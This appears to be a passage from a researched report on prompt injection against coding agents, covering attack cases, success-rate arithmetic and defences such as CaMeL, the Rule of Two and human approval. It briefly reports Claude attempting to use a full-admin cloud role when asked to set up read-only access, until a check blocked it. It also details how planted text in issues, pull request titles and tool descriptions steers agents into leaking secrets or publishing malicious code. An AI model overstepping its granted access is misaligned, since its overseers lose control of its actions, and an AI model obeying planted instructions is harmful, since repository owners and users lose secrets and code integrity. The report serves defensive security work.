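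Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code, but Anthropic's coding results cover only the filter on incoming text. The 12.8% for Fable 5.1 therefore probably overstates the risk to someone using Claude Code with its normal settings. Someone who builds their own agent on the same model can't assume it has either filter.

### Google's missing figure

Google publishes much less. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons information, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, with some exploratory work on misalignment, but prompt injection is not one of its risk areas. VentureBeat found that Gemini 3's launch materials described stronger resistance to injection but gave no number.

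In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, Google describes automated attackers it uses to test its own systems and track improvements, and says it expects no single defence to solve the problem entirely. But a customer choosing a model for a coding agent can't compare this description with a success rate. The 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash is useful mainly because Google publishes no comparable figure.

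PromptArmor says that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, is the only known benchmark to have produced successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer model. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has an interest in having the toughest test. If the claim is true, it also reflects well on Gemini 4 Carbon, because no other known benchmark has produced a successful attack on the model.

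### Whether rare is good enough

Anthropic argues that its coding tests deliberately favour the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, so they can't practise on it, and each failed attempt risks being noticed. This is convincing for a lot of everyday work. If Ana asks an agent on her laptop to fix a bug and it reads three web pages, training and filters have made it unlikely that an attacker could guess which pages, write something that works on an agent they have never seen, and get past the filters on the first try.

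In his essay on the lethal trifecta, Willison dismisses products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is a failing grade. Attackers look for the few attempts that work and reuse them. Anthropic's card makes a related point about email, where an attacker can send the same planted text to a thousand inboxes. An attack that fails on 99% of them still has about ten victims.

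Much of this disagreement is about whether the attacker can rehearse, and the Cline case counts against Anthropic's assumptions. Khan could practise on a copy of Cline's public workflow, and the account that later targeted Cline spent days trying out several issues. Fendley and colleagues have since built a program that automates this kind of rehearsal. The test with 200 attempts may therefore be fairly realistic for an agent that any stranger can start in a public repository.

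Better training may never bring the rate to zero, because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, as David C explained in guidance for the National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. Training changes how likely the model is to follow a planted instruction. A test result of zero means that none of the wordings tried so far has worked.

Companies give employees passwords even though people fall for fraudulent emails, so occasional failures alone are a weak reason to deny credentials to agents trained to resist injection. But a trick that fools one employee may not fool the next, whereas thousands of agents can run on the same model and share its weaknesses. Many attacks that worked on one model also worked on others, and Gray Swan could not have built its benchmark otherwise.

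David C concludes that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. Ana could accept a 1% failure rate in an agent that can only label issues, since the worst result is a wrong label, but she shouldn't accept it in one that can start Tidemark's upload job.

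## How write access enlarges the damage

The harm from a successful attack depends on the agent's credentials, especially on what they let an attacker change, while the model's resistance to planted instructions affects how often attacks succeed. Write access can extend the damage beyond exposing a file's contents, because a changed file can harm everyone who later runs it.

### The cases side by side

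Each row below is marked as an attack on real targets or as a proof of concept by researchers.

| Case | Entry point | Whose credential | Rights held | Within reach | What happened | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server, May 2025 (proof of concept) | Public issue | The repository owner's | Reading private repositories, opening pull requests | Every repository the owner could open | Private details appeared in a public pull request | Nothing |
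| Supabase, mid-2025 (proof of concept) | Support ticket | The project's database role | Reading and writing every row | All customers' data | Private data appeared where a customer could read it | Nothing |
| Amazon Q release, July 2025 (attack) | Pull request that AWS built automatically | AWS's build system's | Committing code that went into releases | Users' files and cloud accounts | AWS shipped instructions to delete both | A syntax error, then a clean release |
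| Nx, August 2025 (attack) | Pull request title | The build pipeline's | Changing the repository, then publishing on npm | Computers of everyone who installed Nx | Attackers stole tokens and made private repositories public | Removal from npm after four hours, though many stolen tokens kept working |
| CodeBreach, August 2025 (proof of concept) | Pull request from an account that passed AWS's filter | An AWS automation account's | Changing code, managing collaborators | Releases of AWS's JavaScript library | Researchers made themselves administrators | The researchers stopped and told AWS |
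| postmark-mcp, September 2025 (attack) | Malicious MCP server | Each user's Postmark login | Sending email | Every email the agent sent | The developer received copies | Deletion from npm, which left installed copies running |
| Google's issue-sorting workflow, December 2025 (proof of concept) | Public issue | The workflow's | Writing to issues and pull requests, plus a cloud token | The workflow's secrets | Test keys appeared in an issue | Google's fix within four days |
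| Cline, February 2026 (attack) | Probably an issue title | Cline's npm token | Publishing the command-line program | Everyone who installed it | About 4,000 downloads included an unwanted program | A clean version after eight hours |
| Comment and Control, April 2026 (proof of concept) | Pull request titles, issues, comments | The workflows' | Reading secrets, posting on GitHub | Secrets on the workflow's machine | Three vendors' agents leaked credentials | Narrow fixes from two vendors |
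| Amazon Q settings flaw, April 2026 (proof of concept) | Settings file in a repository | The developer's | Everything the developer could do | Cloud accounts and other computers | The researchers' program identified an AWS login | AWS's fix in May |
| GitLost, July 2026 (proof of concept) | Public issue | The workflow's | Reading several repositories, commenting | The organisation's private code | A private file appeared in a public comment | Nothing |
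| Azure DevOps, July 2026 (proof of concept) | Pull request description | The reviewer's | Reading several projects, running pipelines, commenting | Projects closed to the attacker | A confidential page appeared in a comment | Nothing |

All four attacks reached victims through software they installed. In three, the attacker stole the right to publish or to put code into a release, and in the fourth the attacker owned the package. This supports the idea that write access matters most, but it also reflects which attacks people notice. A bad release leaves copies that security companies can examine, while a stranger who uses an agent to read one private repository may leave only a comment, which they can delete.

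Cline is the only one of the four cases where an attacker probably got the credential by hijacking an agent. Most of the evidence that agents are easy to hijack therefore comes from demonstrations, while most of the evidence of the damage done with stolen write access comes from conventional credential theft. That evidence still applies to agents, because a code host treats a valid token the same way whoever uses it.

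The attackers in the Amazon Q, Nx and Cline cases all had rights broad enough to get code into releases, but only the Nx attackers are known to have done serious damage.

### Destruction

An attacker can copy a customer database with read access alone but needs write access to delete it. None of the twelve cases shows a hijacked agent destroying a real user's data. The closest public example is the Amazon Q release, whose planted deletion instructions failed because of an error.

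Code is fairly easy to restore, since Git keeps earlier versions and each developer usually has a copy of the history. Customer records are more vulnerable. If Ana and Ben keep their backups in the same cloud account as the paid service, an agent with administrator rights there could delete both the records and the backups.

### Persistence

In most of the demonstrations, the leak ended when the agent finished its task. A change to a repository remains until somebody notices it, and other people and agents may encounter it before then. In October 2026, attackers tampered with 94 GitHub repositories, according to 三村 (2026), in *GhostActionがGitHubの94リポジトリに認証情報窃取マルウェアを混入、偽フォントとVS Code自動タスクを悪用*. They disguised malware as a font file and used Visual Studio Code's automatic tasks to run it. The malware searched for AWS, GitHub, SSH and AI-service credentials, so the next victims were developers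 who worked on the altered projects.

Write access can also make a stranger's text look trustworthy. Suppose a planted issue leads Ana's agent to add a paragraph to Tidemark's contributor guide. When Ben's agent reads the guide a week later, the paragraph appears to come from Ana. GitHub's lockdown mode would have withheld the original issue because its author couldn't change the code, but it would let through a comment that the hijacked agent posted from Ana's account because she has write access.

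None of the twelve cases shows one hijacked agent leaving instructions for another in this way. The Amazon Q attack was similar, but a person with a stolen token planted the instructions.

Some attackers avoid leaving a lasting change. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* describes a November 2026 campaign in which attackers used compromised accounts to open harmless-looking pull requests and then add a malicious script directly to projects' main code. After a workflow had run the script and sent out the secrets, the attackers reversed the change, so anyone reading the current code would have found nothing wrong.

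### Escalation

Escalation means using one right to gain others. CodeBreach is the clearest case, because the right to manage collaborators let Wiz make one of its own accounts an administrator. The same flaw exposed the credentials of three more GitHub accounts, including an AWS employee's personal account.

The right to edit workflows can have a similar effect. GitHub doesn't display a secret once it has been saved, but it supplies secrets to workflows that use them. Someone who can add a workflow can therefore get secrets that their own token can't read. In a repository with publishing keys, the "workflow" scope may be one of the most valuable permissions a token can have.

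The Decoder, reporting on Aikido's research, notes that agents in build pipelines can often run commands or modify repositories, so a single injection may be enough to alter a workflow.

### Spread

A malicious release can harm people who have never used an agent. The Nx packages reached more than a thousand systems in four hours. The JavaScript library in the CodeBreach case could have reached many more. AWS published a new version every week, so an attacker could have added malicious code shortly before a scheduled release and let AWS distribute it.

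GitHub describes a pattern in which attackers steal secrets to publish malicious packages and to get into more projects, where they can repeat the attack. The Nx attackers did this in two rounds, first using permission to publish packages and then permission to change a repository's settings. An attacker with only read access has to find a credential with write access before starting such a chain.

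### The October 2026 workflow campaign

The GhostAction campaign shows what attackers can do with write access to hundreds of accounts. The attackers most likely used leaked personal access tokens, including some collected by password-stealing malware, according to The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026). No report describes the campaign as prompt injection.

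The attackers used each token to add a workflow, disguised as a security audit, to the main code of the victim's repositories under the victim's name. The workflow collected the repository's stored secrets and searched its files for keys to AWS, GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and other services. It also searched the project's entire history, because a key that a developer commits by mistake and then deletes remains in earlier versions.

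The counts below come from several security companies, as The Hacker News reports them.

| Period | Accounts | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| First wave, September 2025 | 327 | 817 |
| 31 August to 30 September 2026 | 373 | 772 (public only) |
| 7 to 9 October 2026 | More than 500 | Tens of thousands |

In the first two periods, the attackers reached between two and three repositories per account, but in October they averaged dozens. Two well-known developers were among the victims. The attackers altered 27 repositories through the account of the developer who wrote the game engine Pyxel. They reached 318 in 16 minutes through the account of Henry Wu, who originally wrote a database tool at Uber. They planted the same workflow through both accounts, so the difference probably reflects how many repositories each could change. Wu had no realistic chance of stopping them by hand because they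 were reaching about 20 repositories a minute.

The October total is uncertain because the title of Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos, Expanding Beyond CI/CD Secrets* (2026) gives a much lower number than the tens of thousands that The Hacker News attributes to Socket on the same day. Socket may have raised its count as it found more. A total in the tens of thousands is plausible, since Aikido's *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories* reports one that large for the November campaign. Both October figures count planted workflows, which steal secrets only when they run.

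Attackers also reuse stolen write access. In *Gheist*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) traced a separate campaign that had planted workflows through more than 850 compromised accounts since mid-September. On 6 October, somebody used 391 compromised accounts, 225 of them also Gheist victims, to rename about 1,461 repositories as pirated software and spread malware through them. Twelve days later, 25 of the Gheist accounts created repositories meant to exploit GitHub's computers, apparently for cryptocurrency mining. Another 57 accounts had already been victims of a campaign in May. An owner who removes a planted workflow without replacing the token may therefore soon face a different attacker.

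A hijacked agent could do some of the same things without anyone stealing its token. If Ana's agent holds a classic token with the repo and workflow scopes, a planted issue could lead it to add a malicious workflow to every repository she can change. The token's permissions would allow this, though it would probably be slower and less reliable than running a script with a stolen token.

### An illustration with 200 attempts

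Suppose each attempt to hijack an agent succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 200 attempts, that is about 87% if p is 1%, and about 18% if p is 0.1%.

The table multiplies these chances by the harm from a successful attack. The harm figures are invented. One unit is one private repository exposed or one user's computer compromised, and it is assumed that the agent can send out what it reads.

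| Agent's rights | Harm if an attack succeeds | Expected harm, p = 1% | Expected harm, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one repository | 1 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| Read all 20 of an organisation's repositories | 20 | 17 | 3.6 |
| Publish releases to 1,000 users | 1,000 | 870 | 180 |

Making the model ten times as resistant cuts the expected harm by a factor of slightly less than five, because at 1% the attacker was already very likely to succeed. Replacing publishing rights with the right to read 20 repositories cuts it by a factor of 50. The factor of 50 depends on the invented numbers. Whatever those numbers are, over 200 attempts the more resistant model makes up for wider rights only if those rights make a successful attack less than about five times as harmful.

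An attacker needs about 69 attempts for an even chance of success if each attempt has a 1% chance of working, and about 693 if each has a 0.1% chance. How much the better model helps therefore depends on how hard the extra attempts are to make, and automation can make them easy. In *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an advisory from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, Robinson (2026) warned of an autonomous campaign that was scanning public repositories for insecure workflows and using them to run code and steal credentials.

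Real attempts are not independent, though. Suppose one agent in a hundred always obeys a certain planted text and the others never do. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks one agent and sends it the text 200 times has only a 1% chance of success. When some targets are more vulnerable than others, the formula overstates what repetition achieves. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same effect in tests where it operated a screen without safeguards. The attacker's success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt, from which the formula predicts about 95% by the fifteenth, but the attacker had succeeded in only 78.6% of cases after 200.

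The formula can also understate the risk. Attackers learn from failures, as Levi did with GitHub's guardrails, so p may rise with each attempt. But a maintainer may notice a run of odd issues and block the account, which ends the attempts early.

Attacks on different organisations also tend to succeed or fail together when their agents run on the same model. For a given average success rate, this doesn't change the expected number of victims, but it raises the chance that there will be none and the chance that there will be very many.

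### When reading is enough

An agent described as read-only can often still post comments, which is a form of write access. A comment was enough to make private files public in the GitLost demonstration, although a comment can't delete a database or publish a release. It may also trigger another workflow that responds to comments.

Read access can also give attackers the credentials they need to write. The private repositories that the Nx attackers exposed contained many valid secrets, and GhostAction's search through old versions was designed to find more. McCarthy and Ramati saw the Gheist attackers copy organisations' private repositories before planting workflows in them. Hours later, someone used cloud credentials from one of those organisations to search its AWS secrets. Those credentials could have come from the copied code or the planted workflow.

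The harm an agent can do with read access depends on what the files contain, which its token's scope doesn't show. If Ben once committed Tidemark's publishing key to the paid service's repository and then deleted it, an agent that can read that repository's history can still find the key. While the key still works, the agent belongs in the last row of the calculation, even though its token can't publish anything.

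### Write access behind a review

Write access is less dangerous when a person has to approve each change. An agent that can only open pull requests can propose a change to Tidemark, but Ana or Ben has to merge it. If the agent can merge and deploy on its own, an attacker who misleads it once can get a harmful change into production.

On 18 May 2026, attackers in the Megalodon campaign added malicious workflows to more than 5,500 open-source repositories in six hours. StepSecurity reports that they targeted projects with weak branch protection, where a stolen account could often change the main code without anyone else's approval.

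On 28 July 2026, GitHub began holding workflow runs that looked malicious in public repositories until a collaborator approved them. McCarthy and Ramati found that every Gheist run they checked in a public repository was still waiting for approval, so the malicious code had never run. The hold doesn't cover private repositories or GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run themselves. The planted workflows ran there, and attackers used what they stole. *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (Zorz, 2026) focuses on this gap. The two groups of repositories may differ in other ways, but the attackers used the same method in both, so the approval step is by far the most likely explanation for the different outcomes.

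The hold was also in effect during GhostAction's October wave. If it held those workflows too, many of the tens of thousands of altered repositories may have lost nothing.

A review helps only if whoever holds the stolen credential can't approve the change or avoid the review. Wiz's administrator account could have approved any pull request in AWS's JavaScript library, and Cline's token for test versions bypassed the approval required for production releases. If Tidemark required Ben to approve every change from Ana's account, a hijacked agent using her login would have to wait for him, unless that login also let it turn off the rule.

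## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Training and filters don't stop every planted instruction, so some defences limit the harm an agent can do when it obeys one. They restrict the agent's credentials, keep untrusted text away from powerful tools, or require a person to approve important steps. Each makes the agent less convenient or less capable.

### Narrower credentials

If Ana gives her issue-sorting agent a fine-grained token that only allows it to read and label Tidemark's issues, a hijacked agent can't open the paid service's code. But each new job may need another token, and Ana has to work out in advance which rights the job requires.

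Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes a way to postpone that decision. The client starts with few scopes. If a request needs more, the server refuses it and names the missing scope, and the client can then ask for a new token. The new token should also include the old scopes, so the agent keeps the rights it needs for other work. This saves Ana from guessing, but the agent's rights tend to grow. If she allows write access for a repair in the morning, an attacker may be able to exploit it that afternoon through a planted issue.

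Agents shouldn't choose their own permissions without a check, even when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which Claude, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control, but an automated check blocked the attempt.

### Short-lived credentials and revocation

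A token that expires after an hour is much less useful to a thief than one that lasts for years, but an hour can be long enough for an attack. The GhostAction attackers altered hundreds of repositories through one account within minutes. A short lifetime also doesn't stop a hijacked agent from misusing its token while the token is valid.

Trusted publishing, which Nx adopted after its attack, applies the same idea to releases by replacing the stored publishing key with a short-lived credential. Ana would also have to switch off publishing with ordinary tokens and keep strangers' text and files out of the publishing workflow, or an attacker could get around trusted publishing.

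If a permanent key leaks, the owner should revoke it and then test that it no longer works, a step that Cline missed. The owner also has to fix whatever exposed the key, or the replacement could leak the same way.

### A separate identity for the agent

When an agent works through Ana's account, GitHub can't distinguish its actions from hers. Auth0, which sells identity software, argues that an agent needs its own managed identity instead of a user's session. If the agent had a separate account, Ben could require a person's approval for anything it proposes, and Ana could revoke its access without losing her own. The logs would also show whether Ana or the agent had acted.

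A separate identity helps only if its rights are narrow, unlike those of AWS's automated account in the CodeBreach case.

Developers can also keep credentials out of the agent's memory. Sophos, a security company, describes a tool called nono that does this and blocks access to sensitive files, using the operating system's kernel to enforce restrictions the model cannot override. This protects against theft, but the agent may still be able to misuse a credential through a tool that holds it. Sandboxes also need maintenance because, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out, someone has to configure each new capability.

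### Applying the Rule of Two

It is hard to narrow an agent's rights when its work needs broad ones. Meta's Rule of Two lets designers choose which of its three properties an agent gives up. In one of its examples, a coding agent working across a company's internal systems needs to access and change production systems, so it gives up untrustworthy inputs. A filter checks who wrote each piece of data before the agent reads it, and people review cases where the filter wrongly blocks something. GitHub's lockdown mode works in much the same way and has a similar drawback.

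The rule applies to each session, so an agent can start a new session with an empty context and a different pair of properties. It can also switch pairs within a session, for example by browsing the internet first and then losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

An empty context doesn't remove everything an attacker may have left behind, though. Two jobs that each satisfy the rule can still be unsafe together if they share a cache, as Cline's did. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and warns that a design can satisfy it and still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

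Ana could use two agents. One reads strangers' issues and has no access to code, while the other edits code and never reads the issues. But the second agent needs some information from the first to be useful. If the first passes on a free-text summary, the summary can include an instruction planted in an issue.

### Six design patterns

In June 2025, researchers from Google, IBM, ETH Zurich, Invariant Labs and other organisations published *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). The patterns are based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The researchers think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees, so each pattern restricts what the agent can do.

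| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the content of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
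| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text without tools | Distort what the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Distort the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes text, such as the user's prompt, once it has served its purpose | Influence the step that reads it |

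Map-reduce would suit Ana's issue sorter well. A separate model for each issue could choose from five labels, and ordinary software could apply the chosen label, much as in OpenAI's Codex repository.

Agents that fix bugs are harder to secure. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider three designs for a coding agent. The first asks the user to confirm sensitive actions. The second lets the agent use only trusted documentation and code, which they say significantly limits its usefulness. The third, which they consider the safest, has a quarantined model convert untrusted documentation into a strict description of a library's functions, with limits such as 30 characters for a function's name. This conversion is likely to remove injected instructions, but it also removes the explanations and examples that make documentation helpful.

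### CaMeL, step by step

The most developed version of the code-then-execute pattern is CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It also checks where each piece of data came from and who may see it, an idea related to Hardy's capabilities.

Suppose issue 12 reports that Tidemark gives the wrong tide times for Dover. Ana asks her agent to check whether the paid service has the same fault and to reply on the issue. The job involves a stranger's text, private code and a public comment, so it has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The steps below apply the account in *CaMeLoT* (2026) to this example.

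1. A privileged model receives Ana's request and the tool descriptions, but not the issue. It writes a short program that fetches the issue, fetches the relevant private code, has a reply drafted and posts it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the issue's text as a variable and tags it with its source and permitted readers.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the issue and the code and drafts the reply. A planted instruction may fool it, but it can only return text to the interpreter.
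4. The interpreter gives the draft the tags of everything that went into it. Because the draft draws on private code, only Ana and Ben may read it.
5. Before posting the comment, the interpreter checks the call and its tags against a security policy. The comment would be public, so the interpreter refuses to post it.

If the issue contains an instruction to delete a repository, nothing is deleted, because the program has no step that deletes anything. If it contains an instruction to put private code in the reply, the tags prevent the leak. But the interpreter would also block an honest reply saying that the paid service has the same fault, so Ana would have to write that reply herself.

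### What CaMeL costs

*SecureClaw* (2026), the paper for a competing defence, reports that in a full run of AgentDojo, none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59 and let a few attacks through. The exact gap deserves some caution because the comparison used adapted software and came from a competitor.

An independent test supports the same conclusion. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. It completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5 when the security policies were off, but 18 with each model when they were on. All the attacks in the completed runs failed with the policies on, while a few succeeded with them off. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool call that the plan would never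 contain, so the planning step alone was generally enough to defeat it.

Better models reduce part of this loss in task success. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL without security policies on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models are better at writing a program for data they haven't seen. They probably can't do much about the loss caused by security policies, since a policy against public replies based on private code blocks those replies however well the model plans.

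None of these tests measured coding. Planning a repair in advance is difficult because the right change depends on what the issue and the code contain. When *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a screen, plans grew to an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

### What CaMeL assumes

CaMeL trusts the user's request and the tool descriptions, since the privileged model reads both. Separating the two models would therefore not protect Ana against a poisoned description like the one in Invariant's addition tool. She would still need to vet and pin her tools.

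CaMeL also can't help if Ana tells the agent to follow whatever instructions are in issue 12, because she has then authorized what the stranger wrote. The same problem appeared in the banking tests, where one task was to pay a bill according to a file's contents and the attacker replaced the file.

The interpreter has to track data without mistakes, and Garby and colleagues found cases in which CaMeL's did not. Some information influenced by a secret remained untagged, and placing untrusted text inside a longer passage could make it count as trusted. They built a successor, Randori, on a small programming language whose data tracking they proved sound with a proof checker. Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its policies, and across three models, attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. Both were the bill-payment case, and they succeeded because Randori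 recovers some usefulness by letting the planning model approve certain uses of untrusted data before it has seen any.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a weakness in systems with several agents. They gave three agents CaMeL protection and asked the first to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The second agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction, and the first agent put the summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Ana's pair of agents could fail in the same way.

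Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the receiving agent's planner never sees the data. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% is small and came entirely from two older models. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, though the attacks didn't adapt to it. The constructed attack is therefore better evidence for the new design than the averages.

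### Approval and its limits

Most projects will let some agents with write access read untrusted text, because the strict alternatives are too limiting. These projects can still require a person to approve a change before it takes effect.

Branch protection can require it for merges, and separate rules can require it for releases and for the automatic tests on outsiders' pull requests. These rules need to cover administrators and automated accounts too. They also cause delays, so if Ben goes on holiday, Tidemark's fixes are held up until he returns.

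Asking users to approve every command works much less well. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary one, and only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

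Anthropic was testing its own product and gives no matching figure for how many harmless commands auto mode blocked. The testers had little to lose in an artificial environment, so developers might be more careful with their own code. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, though each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people.

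Many developers have stopped reviewing commands one by one. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have at some point turned them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that having the developer confirm every sensitive action undermines the purpose of a coding agent, which is to automate the work. They also doubt that it is secure, because a hijacked agent can add a reference to a malicious package in the code and leave the developer to install it.

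This is a strong argument against having people approve every step, but a weaker one against having them approve a few important ones. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but the higher rate suggests that people read a proposal when it comes at a natural stopping point. A merge or a release is also a good point for review, provided the reviewer reads the code and not just the agent's summary. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even with auto mode on.

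### What official guidance requires

The MCP specification contains the firmest rules, but it makes authorisation optional. A server that supports authorisation must check that each token was issued for that server, and must not pass the client's token to another service. These rules make it harder to use a token stolen from one server on another. They don't stop a hijacked agent from misusing its own access, because the agent presents a valid token to the server it was issued for.

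Least privilege and short token lifetimes are only recommendations. The specification advises clients to request only the scopes they need, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) advises services to issue short-lived tokens. The rules cover only servers reached over the web. A server running as a local program on Ana's laptop should instead take its credentials from its environment. Amazon Q exposed developers' cloud keys to a stranger's program through that environment.

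OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released a list of the ten main risks for agentic applications in December 2025. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the list introduces "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires. Least agency adds to least privilege because two agents with the same token can differ in how much they do before anyone checks. The controls the list recommends are voluntary. It also classifies its examples a little loosely, since OWASP (2025) files the GitHub MCP demonstration under supply chain risks although every component in it was genuine.

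The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper, published in February, that imposes no requirements. It drew more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo was due to present the next steps in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) at a conference in November. NIST has also proposed versions of its general security controls for single agents and for groups of agents.

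### The controls against the cases

The table rates each control as if it had been well configured and the only one in place. "Separation" means keeping untrusted text, files and code away from powerful rights. "Approval" means requiring a person's consent before an outsider's build, a merge, a release or another consequential action. The table rates approval as "stopped" only where the attacker would have needed consent that nobody had reason to give, and as "reduced" where someone would have had to notice a problem.

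| Case | Narrower rights | Short-lived credentials | Separation | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant's addition tool | Stopped | Reduced | Missed | Missed |
| GitHub MCP server | Stopped | Missed | Stopped | Reduced |
| Supabase | Stopped | Missed | Stopped | Reduced |
| Amazon Q release | Stopped | Reduced | Stopped | Stopped |
| Nx | Stopped | Reduced | Stopped | Stopped |
| CodeBreach | Reduced | Reduced | Stopped | Reduced |
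| postmark-mcp | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Google's issue-sorting workflow | Reduced | Reduced | Stopped | Reduced |
| Cline | Reduced | Reduced | Stopped | Missed |
| Comment and Control | Reduced | Reduced | Stopped | Reduced |
| Amazon Q settings flaw | Reduced | Reduced | Stopped | Reduced |
| GitLost | Stopped | Missed | Stopped | Reduced |
| Azure DevOps | Stopped | Missed | Stopped | Reduced |

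Separation would have stopped the Cline attack only if it had covered the shared cache as well as the agent's token. Approval is rated "missed" for that attack because Cline already required it for production releases and the stolen token bypassed it. For the Amazon Q settings flaw, separation means opening unfamiliar repositories in a sandbox without credentials.

Separation has the best record, but the table doesn't show how much useful work it prevents. It would have stopped the Supabase leak by keeping the agent that read customers' tickets from also using the rest of the database, but a developer may need that data to answer the tickets. Narrowing an agent's rights often gets in the way less. In the GitLost test, an agent limited to the public repository could still have answered most questions from strangers.

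None of the four controls would have caught postmark-mcp, because the package needed permission to send email and used it when the user expected it to. That case called for version pinning or a list of approved publishers.
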